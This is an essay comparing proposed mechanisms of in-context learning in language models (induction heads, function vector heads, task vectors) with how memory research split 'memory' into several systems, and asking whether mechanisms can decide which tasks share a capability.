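Function vectors are a second candidate mechanism for in-context learning, after the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues proposed. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, based on steps 1 to 3 above. They classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads.

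The sets of induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models they had no head in common, and in the other five they shared 5 to 15% of their heads. But the two scores were related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked equally high on the function vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages, and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, particularly in larger models. Removing induction heads lowered it less, though still more than removing random heads.

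They suspected that some heads counted as induction heads were contributing to few-shot tasks in another way, so they repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy by about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

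The two kinds of head also developed at different times. In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies during training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

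Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction heads may be an early form of function vector heads, which the better mechanism gradually replaces. This fits the one-way change from induction heads to function vector heads, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. In that case, function vector heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them still hurt performance a lot. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation, but call both conjectures. As a more direct test, they suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

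### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with their own result mainly to the choice of measure. When they tested their models with Olsson's measure, the fall in prediction error over the course of a text, the result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in the largest models. Both findings can therefore be correct for the measures used.

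Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy and found that induction heads mattered a great deal, so the choice of measure can't explain why their result conflicts with Yin and Steinhardt's. Yin and Steinhardt trace the difference to the overlap between the two kinds of head. When they didn't control for the overlap, they too found that induction heads mattered for few-shot accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova's largest effects also came from their artificial tasks, which a model must solve from the prompt. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks involve relations that a model could know from training. Induction heads may well matter more when a model can't rely on relations it already knows, but settling that would require testing the same models on both kinds of task, with the same controls.

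The comparison also favors function vector heads. A head's function vector score is its causal effect on few-shot prompts, so choosing heads by this score selects heads that affect few-shot answers. Induction heads are chosen by their attention to random tokens, which doesn't involve few-shot tasks. Removing the overlapping heads from the induction group makes the comparison less even, because those heads have the strongest effect on few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which prevents the selection from fitting particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. Their results are good evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on a small group of heads that mostly aren't typical induction heads, but weaker evidence that induction as an operation contributes nothing, since the heads they left intact may be using it.

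Different ways of searching can also find different heads for the same task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect on few-shot answers, and separately by how consistently they represent a concept when the prompt format changes. The top heads in the two rankings sit in similar layers, but the two top-20 lists barely overlap. A study that looked only for stable representations would therefore miss most of the heads that drive the answer.

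### What a single vector can't carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the original prompt. They derived this for simplified transformers and tested a consequence in real ones.

In the simplified model, the network estimates a matrix W that turns an input x into an answer y = Wx. A single example yields a matrix of rank one, whose outputs all lie along a single line. Such a matrix can't swap two words, because it can only swap an input with itself or its exact negative. If y = Wx and x = Wy, then x and y both lie on W's line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

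Dong and colleagues therefore built tasks that run in both directions at once, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to change the case of each letter. They gave Llama-7B ten examples and compared its ordinary few-shot accuracy with its accuracy when it had only the task vector:

| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, task vector |
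|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

On letter case, the model made no mistakes with examples and was close to guessing with the vector. The vector usually led it to the right letter but not the right case. The derivation allows a swap for antonyms if opposites are roughly negatives of each other, and accuracy on antonyms stayed at 73% in both directions.

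The English–French row is harder to interpret because the model with ten examples also fell to 54%, so part of the difficulty on such tasks comes from the model itself. The letter-case result doesn't have this problem. In that task, the model must use information from the examples that a single task vector leaves out, so the vector can't be the whole mechanism even for an easy task. Inserting a different vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt helped by only one or two percentage points on the two-way tasks.

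### Several circuits in small transformers

Researchers who train a small transformer know exactly what data it saw and can trace more of its computation. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states, and the training data came from a fixed number of chains, K.

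A network can predict well in two ways. It can count what has happened in the sequence so far, or it can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and look up that chain's probabilities, which it has stored in its weights. Either way it can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighboring states. Gibson and colleagues found networks using all four combinations:

| Strategy | What the network takes from the sequence | Where its prediction comes from | Handles new chains |
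|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | How often each state occurs | Those frequencies | Yes, roughly |
| G2 | Which states followed the current one before | Those frequencies | Yes, as well as possible |
| M1 | How often each state occurs | A stored chain | No |
| M2 | How often each pair of states occurs | A stored chain | No |

To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average, and measured how far the predictions moved. The circuit for G2 is an induction head. M2 uses a different arrangement. The early layers encode each pair of neighboring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last layer combines the average with the current state:

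φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ),  prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Here λ is the encoding of a pair, and ψ is the final step that turns the average φ and the current state sₙ into probabilities. The average φ behaves like a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues copied it from a sequence made by chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted with chain B's probabilities.

The strategy a network reached depended on how many chains it was trained on and for how long. Every network began with G1. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then moved to M1 and gradually to M2, while those trained on more jumped to G2. Networks trained on between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains later switched from G2 to M2 and lost their ability to predict new chains, though the upper figure is partly extrapolated from shorter runs. Networks using G2 and M2 can both predict familiar chains well, but only those using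 G2 adapt to chains absent from their training data. The two mechanisms therefore give networks different capabilities.

A single trained network can also contain several mechanisms. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on lists of facts such as "dc = c", where the letters stand for elements of a mathematical group (a set with a rule that combines any two elements into one). The meaning of the letters changed from list to list, so the network had to work out its answers from the facts in each list. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, including on groups that were not in its training data.

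The researchers wrote programs for five strategies, applied them in a fixed order, and counted how many problems each could solve. Repeating an identical earlier fact covered 67.9% of the training problems, averaged over lists of different lengths. Reversing an earlier fact, which uses "ab = c" to answer "ba =", covered another 12.1%. Two other strategies covered most of the rest. One recognizes the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged. For example, if "dc = c", then d is the identity, so "dp" is p. The other eliminates answers that the earlier facts rule out.

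These percentages show what the strategies could solve but not which ones the network used, so the researchers also patched activations. A single attention head did most of the copying, with an effect of 0.91 on the probability of the right answer. No other head's effect exceeded 0.08. The same head handled reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48, but only when there was no identical fact to copy.

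### One capability, several, or one function

The evidence so far is compatible with three views of in-context learning.

On one view, in-context learning is a single capability with parts, much as reading is one ability that needs both eyesight and knowledge of a language. Function vector heads support this view, because the same few heads carry the task whether the examples show antonyms or capital cities. So do the heads that begin as induction heads and end up carrying task information, which suggest that the model builds one mechanism out of the other. The strongest support could come from an experiment that Yin and Steinhardt propose, which would test whether function vector heads form in a model that has never had induction heads. If they don't, the two kinds of head belong to one developing system. If they form normally, the early overlap may be a coincidence of which heads were available.

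Another view is that "in-context learning" names several capabilities. Induction heads and function vector heads have opposite effects on its two standard measures, the fall in prediction error and the gain from examples. Memory researchers call this pattern a double dissociation and have used it to argue for separate memory systems. This seems to me enough to stop using one name for what the two measures capture. It is not enough to divide few-shot learning itself into several capabilities, because Yin and Steinhardt's main result is an average over 19 tasks. To justify that division, researchers would need two few-shot tasks in the same model, such as recognizing a familiar relation and learning arbitrary labels, where removing one group of heads ruins only the first task and removing another ruins only the second. They would also need to say in advance how different two mechanisms have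 to be to count as distinct, or sorting tasks by mechanism becomes circular.

The third view is that the mechanisms all carry out one function, which researchers should describe at a higher level. The usual candidate is Bayesian inference, in which a model starts with degrees of belief in several hypotheses and updates them on the evidence. Pan and colleagues describe a theory by Xie and colleagues that a language model learns many latent "concepts" in training and uses the examples in a prompt to identify the right one. That would explain why random labels do so little harm, since the inputs and the format already indicate the concept.

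Gibson's networks show how one rule could cover different circuits. A Bayesian who knew that a sequence came from one of K equally likely chains would predict

p(next state) = Σₖ P(chain k | sequence) · Tₖ(current state, next state)

where Tₖ holds the transition probabilities of chain k. M2 approximates this calculation. G2 approximates the same calculation for someone who knows only the distribution from which the chains came, and so has to consider every possible chain. The induction head and the task vector then differ in their starting assumptions and not in the rule they follow.

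The rule covers less than it seems to. G1 and M1 ignore the order of the states, which a Bayesian with all the evidence would use. Two networks that follow the same rule with different starting assumptions also behave differently on a new chain, so calling both Bayesian leaves out the difference a user would most want to know about. If researchers can choose the starting assumptions freely, they can make almost any pattern of answers look Bayesian. The view would be convincing if they first fixed those assumptions from the training data and then predicted how a model's answers shift as examples accumulate, whichever mechanism it uses. Gibson and colleagues could compare their networks with exact predictors because they had generated the chains themselves, but nobody has a comparable list of the concepts in a large language model's training text.

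## How the study of memory divided one construct into several

Researchers who study human memory have also argued for decades about whether it is one capability or several. Tulving (1999), in *Study of memory*, recalls that when he collected his first data in 1957, he would not have understood the question of how many kinds of learning there were. By 1999 he thought there were probably more than four memory systems. Evidence from damaged brains did much to change his mind, so the case is a useful comparison for researchers who remove parts of language models.

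### The patient H.M.

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville operated on H.M., a 27-year-old man whose epileptic seizures had left him unable to work. Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, reaching about 8 cm back from their tips. This tissue probably included the amygdala and the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe.

The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer recognize the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the tests that the psychologist Brenda Milner gave him in April 1955. He gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a standard memory scale where 100 is also average. Half an hour after lunch, he could not name anything he had eaten or remember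 having eaten. Yet his early memories seemed intact, and he could hold a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him.

The operation had therefore damaged H.M.'s ability to form lasting new memories but spared his intelligence and his ability to keep something briefly in mind. Scoville and Milner did not suggest that any lasting learning had survived. Their only evidence about skills suggested that it had not, since H.M.'s mother said that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them.

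### Learning without recollection

Milner later asked H.M. to trace a pattern while he could see it only in a mirror, which reverses the direction the hand seems to move. People are clumsy at this at first and improve with practice. *The Evolution of Multiple Memory Systems* (Sherry and Schacter, 1987) reports that H.M. learned this and other motor skills at a normal or near-normal rate, even though he said he had never done the tasks before. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) reports that he kept the skill for a year. The patients in that study also transferred the skill normally to a new pattern, so they had learned more than a fixed set of movements.

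These results left open the possibility that amnesia spares only the learning of movements. Cohen and Squire (1980) tested this by having patients with amnesia and healthy controls practice reading mirror-reversed words. Both groups got faster by similar amounts. The patients did not remember the words and often did not remember doing the task. Cohen and Squire described this as a difference between "knowing how" and "knowing that".

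Other researchers had already found signs of this division in healthy people. Sherry and Schacter cite a 1920 study by Smith and McDougall, in which people's progress on tasks that needed repetition, such as learning to type, was unrelated to how well they recognized pictures they had seen once. Few memory researchers pursued the finding, perhaps because two tests can be uncorrelated for many reasons. Researchers found it harder to ignore patients who learned a skill at the normal rate but could not remember the lessons.

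### Single and double dissociations

When damage impairs one task and spares another, researchers call the result a *single dissociation*. For example, amnesia impairs recall and spares mirror reading. The spared task may just need less from a system that both tasks share, so a single dissociation does not prove that they depend on separate systems. A weak car battery may light the dashboard but fail to start the engine.

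A *double dissociation* adds a second kind of damage with the opposite effect. A difference in difficulty alone then can't explain the results, because patients can still do each task after damage that impairs the other.

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, looked for this pattern in patients with amnesia and patients with Parkinson's disease but no dementia. Parkinson's disease disrupts the neostriatum, a deep brain structure made up of the caudate nucleus and the putamen. In their task, later called the weather prediction task, the participant sees one or more of four cards with geometric shapes, predicts rain or sunshine, and then learns the right answer. Each card predicts the weather only some of the time. If a card appears with sunshine on three trials out of four, someone who remembers only the rainy trial will do worse than someone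 who gradually picks up the tendency.

The patients with amnesia learned the task normally but had very poor memory of the training, while the patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but failed to learn the task. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the two damaged regions support separate learning systems that work in parallel, and that the neostriatum is essential for gradually learning habits, including those that involve no movement.

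Both halves of this result need qualification. The patients with amnesia kept up with healthy people early in training but fell behind later, probably because healthy people also began to use what they remembered of earlier trials. The Parkinson's half depends on whether the task tests habit learning. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did poorly on weather prediction, and concluded that the task depends on explicit processes, which people can put into words. Only the Parkinson's patients did poorly on a different task, in which people have to combine features in a way that is hard to describe. Price's results therefore weaken the 1996 study's use of the weather task but support its broader claim that Parkinson's disease damages an implicit form of learning.

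### Criteria for a separate memory system

Researchers cannot tell from dissociations how different two mechanisms must be to count as separate systems. Sherry and Schacter proposed that a memory system consists of mechanisms for acquiring, retaining and retrieving information that work together by certain rules, and that two systems are distinct when their rules are fundamentally different. Researchers who want to divide in-context learning into several capabilities also have to decide how different the mechanisms must be.

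This requires more than a difference in location or content. If one part of the brain stored faces and another stored places, but both stored and retrieved in the same way, Sherry and Schacter would not call them multiple memory systems. They do allow two systems to share components, as long as the components interact differently in each.

They also explained why evolution might produce more than one system. They appealed to *functional incompatibility*, meaning that the features that make a mechanism good at one job can make it unable to do another. Some birds learn songs only during a sensitive period, accept only certain kinds of sound, and resist changing what they have learned. Chickadees hide several hundred items of food a day and remember where they put them. If chickadees remembered hiding places by the rules of song learning, they would remember only food they hid during the sensitive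 period, and would keep returning to places they had already emptied.

Sherry and Schacter found the same kind of conflict between human skills and memories of events. Learning a skill requires extracting what stays the same across attempts and discarding the rest, while remembering an event requires keeping the details that distinguish it from other events. This argument gives a reason to expect separate systems where a dissociation suggests them, but it doesn't establish that any particular pair of tasks uses two systems.

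Schacter and Tulving (1994) proposed three criteria for a memory system. It should support a large class of tasks, regardless of the particular materials. Researchers should be able to list its properties, such as the kind of information it handles, its rules of operation and its basis in the brain, and say how it relates to other systems. Finally, dissociations should converge, recurring across different tasks, materials, groups of people and research methods, so a dissociation between two tasks in a single experiment would not be enough.

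On these grounds they distinguished five systems, and *Memory systems of 1999* reviewed them against evidence from brain imaging. Tulving illustrates most of them with the example of a person reading "AARDVARKS EAT ANTS" on a screen. The example does not cover procedural memory, so the last row uses mirror reading.

| System | What it stores | How it can show later |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A temporary sketch of the display | Repeating the sentence at once |
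| Perceptual representation system | What the words look like | Completing "A-D-AR-" as "aardvark" |
| Semantic memory | The fact that aardvarks eat ants | Answering a question about their diet |
| Episodic memory | The experience of reading the sentence on that occasion | Recollecting that occasion |
| Procedural memory | Skills built up through practice | Reading mirror-reversed text faster |

Tulving based the division between semantic and episodic memory partly on a patient called K.C., who suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1980. K.C. could not recollect a single event from any period of his life. He still knew mathematics, geometry and history, could play chess, and could find his family's summer cottage on a map. He could also learn new facts, though slowly.

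Evidence for the perceptual system came partly from healthy people. In an experiment by Tulving and two colleagues, participants read long lists of words and later took two tests. One asked whether they recognized each word, and the other asked them to complete fragments, such as "A-AS-N" for "assassin". Recognizing a word was statistically independent of completing its fragment. If people recognized 60% of the words and completed 50% of the fragments, for example, independence would mean that they did both for 30% of the words. If both tests had drawn on the same memory of a word, people who recognized it should have been more likely to complete its fragment. Priming, the improvement in handling a word that comes from having seen it recently, therefore had to be classified separately. Sherry and Schacter had already noted that it did not fit comfortably with either habits or memories of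 events.

### Can a single system produce the dissociations?

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that even a double dissociation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that two groups of patients have the following average scores:

- group P scores 50 on task 1 and 80 on task 2
- group Q scores 80 on task 1 and 50 on task 2

A single internal quantity could explain both results if more of it helped with task 1 and interfered with task 2. But if a healthy group scores 90 on both tasks, task 2 scores fall from 80 to 50 and then rise to 90 as task 1 scores increase. No single quantity can produce this pattern if more of it always helps or always hurts performance on a given task. Dunn and Kirsner called the pattern a *reversed association*, because the two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Explaining it requires at least two quantities, but these could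 be two adjustable properties of one system.

In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki (1998) offered a single-system account of a finding by Knowlton and Squire. After seeing examples of a category, patients with amnesia could tell new members from non-members as well as healthy people could, but were worse at saying which examples they had seen.

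In Nosofsky and Zaki's model, people store individual examples and use them for both judgments. The similarity between a test item and a stored example is

s = e^(−c·d)

where d is how different the two are and c is the person's memory sensitivity. A low c makes different items seem alike. A simplified calculation with one stored example and invented distances shows how this can produce the dissociation. Let the old item have a distance of 0 from the stored example, a new member of the category 1, and a non-member 8. If a person chooses between two items in proportion to their similarity to the stored example, the model predicts these percentages of correct choices:

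| Judgment | High sensitivity (c = 2) | Low sensitivity (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old item or new member | 88% | 62% |
| New member or non-member | almost 100% | 97% |

Without a second memory system, the model shows that lower sensitivity severely impairs recognition but barely affects categorization. Nosofsky and Zaki found a similar pattern in healthy people whose memory they weakened by testing them after different delays. The model also predicted that amnesia would affect late stages of probabilistic learning more than early ones.

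Another objection concerned the categorization test itself. *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* discusses E.P., a patient with profound amnesia who categorized almost normally but recognized items no better than chance. The paper gives evidence that people may be able to pass such tests without seeing the training examples. If so, a patient's success is weak evidence of what the patient has retained.

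Defenders of separate memory systems replied with the same kind of argument. *Journey to the Center of the Category* (2001) argues that people categorize an item by comparing it with a prototype, a kind of average of the category, but recognize it from individual examples they have memorized. On this view, healthy people are better than people with amnesia at memorizing examples, and the original interpretation, that the two tasks use separate systems, still holds.

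The single-system model seems to explain categorization and recognition well, where the two judgments use the same materials and differ mainly in how much detail they need. It explains the results from the Parkinson's patients less well, because a lower c should have impaired their memory of the training before it impaired their predictions. But a double dissociation doesn't always rule out a single system. *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* reproduced both single and double dissociations between identifying briefly shown words and recognizing them, using a one-system model in which only the quality of encoding varied. The case for several systems is strongest where many kinds of evidence agree, as they do for the distinction between skills and memories of events, which is supported by studies of patients, monkeys and healthy people given drugs that impair memory.

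### Disputes about where to divide memory

Some researchers accept that there are several memory systems but divide them differently. The usual taxonomy depends heavily on consciousness, since people consciously recollect events but show priming and skills without recollection. Katharina Henke (2010) proposed dividing memory by how the brain processes information. She distinguished the rapid encoding of flexible associations, the slow encoding of rigid associations, and the rapid encoding of single items. On her account, the hippocampus can form new associations quickly whether or not the person is conscious of them, so a conscious task and an unconscious one could belong to the same category.

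This is close to Sherry and Schacter's requirement that separate memory systems operate by different rules. One test is whether amnesia also impairs unconscious learning that requires quick, flexible associations. If it does, conscious recollection was the wrong marker for what H.M. had lost, even though his recollection was impaired.

Rubin (2021) replaced the hierarchy of types with three dimensions: how explicit a memory is, whether it refers to oneself, and whether it includes a scene. Episodic memory is high on all three, but a memory can also fall in between. *Multiple Memory Subsystems* reviews findings that different parts of a single brain structure, such as the hippocampus or the striatum, can support opposing kinds of memory, so researchers can't assign one type of memory to each structure.

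Under these proposals, "memory" still covers several things. They show that researchers can agree to split a construct long before they agree on its parts.

### What became of "memory"

Philosophers have asked whether memory is a *natural kind*, a category like gold whose members share underlying properties, so that what researchers learn from some members holds for the rest. Kourken Michaelian (2011) argued that memory systems determine what kinds of memory there are, and that researchers should characterize each system at three levels: the task it performs, the procedure it uses and its physical basis. On this approach, he concluded, the systems people call memory have too little in common to form a natural kind.

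Sen Cheng and Markus Werning (2016) defended one of the parts, episodic memory. They proposed that it represents sequences of events from a person's experience and lets the person simulate them again. They argued that only episodic memory meets these conditions, that it depends mainly on the hippocampus, and that activity there explains its properties. If they are right, episodic memory has the common cause that memory in general lacks.

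Both positions can be right, because Michaelian's concerns memory in general and Cheng and Werning's concerns one subtype, episodic memory. Cheng and Werning's claim is easier to undermine. If remembering an event turns out to use several mechanisms that often operate independently, or if Henke is right that the hippocampus also does unconscious work, the boundary they draw may have to move.

Researchers who divided memory into several systems did not conclude that people have no memory. Tulving uses "memory" to mean a general capacity to acquire, retain and use information. He therefore tries to say "recollection of an event" instead of "memory for an event", which would literally mean a general capacity for one event. The general word survives because it describes what the systems achieve without implying that they achieve it in the same way, whereas "libido" implied a fluid that could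 be dammed. Doctors still need a word for a patient's complaint before they know its cause, and researchers need one for the field that compares the systems.

Memory turned out not to be a single system, but the word could still be used to summarize what people can retain. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the single system was a hypothetical construct and the summary was an intervening variable. A psychologist can say that H.M.'s memory was poor, but needs a more specific term to explain why he failed at recall and succeeded at mirror tracing.

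### What carries over to language models

Reasoning from dissociations does not depend on neurons, so the same cautions apply to models. Removing a component may impair one task and spare another only because the spared task is easier. The double dissociation between induction heads and function vector heads comes from one family of experiments. By Schacter and Tulving's criterion, it should also recur across other tasks, materials and ways of intervening. The objection about E.P. applies too, because a model may pass a few-shot test using only the test items.

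Models let researchers run these tests much more exactly. Scoville and Milner could not be sure which tissue H.M. had lost without examining his brain after death, and every operation that had damaged the hippocampus had also destroyed the amygdala, so they could only compare patients. One woman, whose surgery stopped short of the hippocampus, had a memory score of 125, which suggested that the amygdala mattered little. Zola-Morgan and Squire (1984), in *Preserved learning in monkeys with medial temporal lesions*, had to reproduce H.M.'s removal in monkeys to compare it with damage to a neighboring region. In a model, a researcher can remove one attention head, restore it exactly, and then remove another, using the same model on the same prompts as the control.

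Researchers can also weaken a component gradually, which makes Dunn and Kirsner's test practical. They could multiply the output of the function vector heads by 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, recording few-shot accuracy and the fall in prediction error each time, and do the same with the induction heads. They would then plot one measure against the other. If all the points lay on one steadily rising or falling curve, a single quantity could explain both measures. Otherwise, they would need at least two quantities.

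Even when researchers remove a component exactly, the result can be hard to interpret, because other components may compensate and an unnatural replacement value may disrupt later layers. Findings are also easier to generalize across people than across models. People's brains share a broad layout because they share an evolutionary history, so Milner could expect damage to the same region in other patients to have similar effects, and it did. Separately trained models need not have corresponding heads, so researchers have to find the mechanism again in each one before they can say that a division holds for models in general.

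Sherry and Schacter's evolutionary argument applies only partly to language models. Birds evolved to solve separate problems, whereas a language model's initial training has one objective, to predict the next token. Still, one objective can include incompatible demands. Gibson and colleagues' small networks could not handle a new chain with a stored list of familiar ones, but they could by counting what followed each state. That difference in rules would meet Sherry and Schacter's standard for separate memory systems better than finding that two tasks use different heads.

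The role of consciousness has no clear equivalent in models. Much of the memory taxonomy began with patients who improved at a task while saying that they had never seen it. A model's statement about what it remembers is text shaped by its training, and nobody has shown that it can serve the same purpose as a patient's report. Henke's division by processing mode would be easier to apply to models, because researchers can measure how many examples a model needs and how flexibly it uses them without relying on what it says it remembers.

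## Whether mechanisms can settle which tasks share a capability

Memory researchers often assigned two tasks to one system when damage to a single part of the brain impaired both, and to two systems when it impaired only one. This practice assumes that two tasks draw on the same capability if they engage the same mechanism, which seems to apply to language models too. A researcher could compare the circuits a model uses to translate from examples and to label from examples to find out whether "few-shot learning" is one ability.

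*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares tasks by finding a circuit for each and measuring how many edges, or connections between components, the circuits share. Circuits for formal tasks, which concern the rules of language, overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, which concern its use.

How much two circuits overlap depends partly on the measure used. Intersection over union divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number of edges in at least one of them, while recall is the share of one circuit's edges that the other contains. If circuit A has 50 edges and circuit B has those 50 plus 150 others, their intersection over union is only 0.25, but B's recall of A is 100%. Someone still has to decide whether tasks whose circuits overlap this way share a capability.

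Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that researchers can't use mechanisms to decide neutrally which tasks share a capability. They write about brains and describe three problems, each of which a researcher can solve only by assuming answers to the others.

### Which capacity a task elicits

In the stop-signal task, a person presses a key whenever a face appears, unless a signal to stop comes before they press it. Psychologists use the task to measure response inhibition, the capacity to hold back an action that has already begun. They rely on what Francken and colleagues call a *task model*, a set of assumptions about how the stimulus engages the capacity and how the capacity produces the response.

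The task model here is a race between preparing the key press and canceling it. Suppose a person takes 500 milliseconds to press the key after seeing the face, and 250 to cancel the press after the stop signal. If the signal comes 200 milliseconds after the face, the person cancels at 450 and succeeds. If it comes at 300, canceling would take until 550, so the person presses the key. By varying the delay, psychologists estimate how long each person needs to stop, and they treat a longer time as a sign of weaker inhibition.

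In the Simon task, the stimulus sometimes appears on the right when the correct key is on the left. People respond more slowly on these trials, supposedly because they start to respond on the side of the stimulus and have to stop themselves. On that account, the Simon task also measures response inhibition. But a psychologist could equally describe it as a test of choosing between responses.

A correlation between the two tasks wouldn't settle this, because it shows agreement about response inhibition only if we already assume that both tasks measure it. Researchers need evidence about the capacity that doesn't come from task performance, so they turn to mechanisms. But even if they could safely infer a cognitive process from brain activity, which is disputed, they would still have to say when two mechanisms are the same.

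### Which differences between mechanisms matter

Francken and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, but they become magnetic in different ways. Lightning may have magnetized the lodestone, a manufacturer made the ceramic magnet by compacting heated powder in a magnetic field, and the electromagnet needs a current in a coil. Whether they count as one kind of thing or three depends on whether we group them by what they do or by how they come to do it.

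No two mechanisms are physically identical, so calling two of them the same means ignoring some differences. If researchers counted every difference, they would have to assign each brain its own kinds of mechanism, and even assign new kinds to the same brain from one moment to the next.

Whether two processes count as the same mechanism can depend on how much detail the description includes. For example, people use expectations to make sense of noisy pictures, but researchers dispute how the brain does this. It might suppress signals that match the expectation, so that only the surprising part passes on, or strengthen those signals until they outcompete the others. Both processes use prediction to improve perception, so they count as one mechanism under that general description, but not under a more detailed one, because they have opposite effects on the same signals.

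Francken and colleagues answer that a difference matters if it is relevant to the phenomenon the researcher wants to explain, predict or control. This is sensible, but it makes the rule circular. The researcher studied the mechanism to find out where one capability ends and another begins, but must already know this to classify the mechanism.

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare language models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes that the question "what is the circuit for capability X" has no single answer for models with about a billion parameters, because different model families produce the same behavior through different circuits. It compares this with vision, which relies on different proteins in vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and arthropods such as insects. Biologists still say that all these animals see. Someone who applied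 the same-mechanism rule strictly would have to deny that they all see, or describe the mechanism loosely enough to cover all three groups.

### Where a mechanism ends

An electromagnet attracts nothing without a power source, but it is unclear whether the source is part of the magnet or only a condition for its working. Temperature also affects a magnet's strength, and hardly anyone would call the temperature of the room part of the magnet. Similarly, if the brain strengthens the signals it expects, the weaker signals they outcompete could be part of the mechanism or part of its background.

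Researchers usually draw the boundary by comparing patients with healthy people, or brain activity during a task with activity at rest, and keeping whatever makes a difference. But the result depends on what they compare. If a laboratory compares the Simon task with rest, the mechanism it finds will include the parts of the brain used to see the stimulus and move the finger. If it compares trials where the stimulus and response are on opposite sides with trials where they are on the same side, most of those parts drop out. The second comparison isolates response inhibition only if inhibition is the main difference between the two kinds of trial, which is what the laboratory wanted to test.

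### Mechanisms for every behavior

The philosopher Beate Krickel's "triviality problem" is another difficulty for inferring a list of capacities from the brain. Philosophers usually identify a mechanism partly by the phenomenon it produces, so they can look for one behind almost any behavior. The blog post *On Inferring Mechanisms In Cognitive Science* describes a related worry about a definition that counts anything as a behavior's mechanism if disrupting it disrupts the behavior. On that definition, driving a car and changing lanes each have a mechanism.

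A language model has internal parts that answer questions about cities whose names begin with P. Nobody would list this as a capability, so having a mechanism isn't enough to make something count as one. Krickel concludes that neural mechanisms alone can't provide a meaningful list of capacities, although they can be indirect evidence about which list best organizes the facts.

Broader descriptions don't solve the problem. Krickel and Goddu's *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology* discusses the proposal that the amygdala directs the brain's resources to whatever is relevant to the organism. The prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus do that too, so this description does little to distinguish the amygdala from them.

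They propose identifying capacities by how they develop. Human grammar and birdsong would involve the same capacity if the same developmental mechanism produced both, provided it was necessary and had no backup. For language models, researchers would then look at training, during which Yin and Steinhardt saw some induction heads turn into function vector heads. But every head in a model changes under the same training rule, so at a broad enough level of description they all share a developmental mechanism. Researchers would again have to choose the level.

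### Sorting tasks before naming capacities

Some philosophers would sort the tasks before deciding which capacities there are. Figdor, in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*, argued that an adequate list of cognitive capacities depends on an adequate classification of tasks. Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, turned this idea into a procedure, illustrated with a hypothetical study of working memory:

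1. Collect the tasks that published papers use to study working memory.
2. Group the tasks in several ways, for example by their history, by the brain activity they produce and by how similar experts think they are.
3. Combine the groupings, giving each a weight that suits the purpose of the study.
4. Test the combined grouping in its intended use.
5. Give each group a name.

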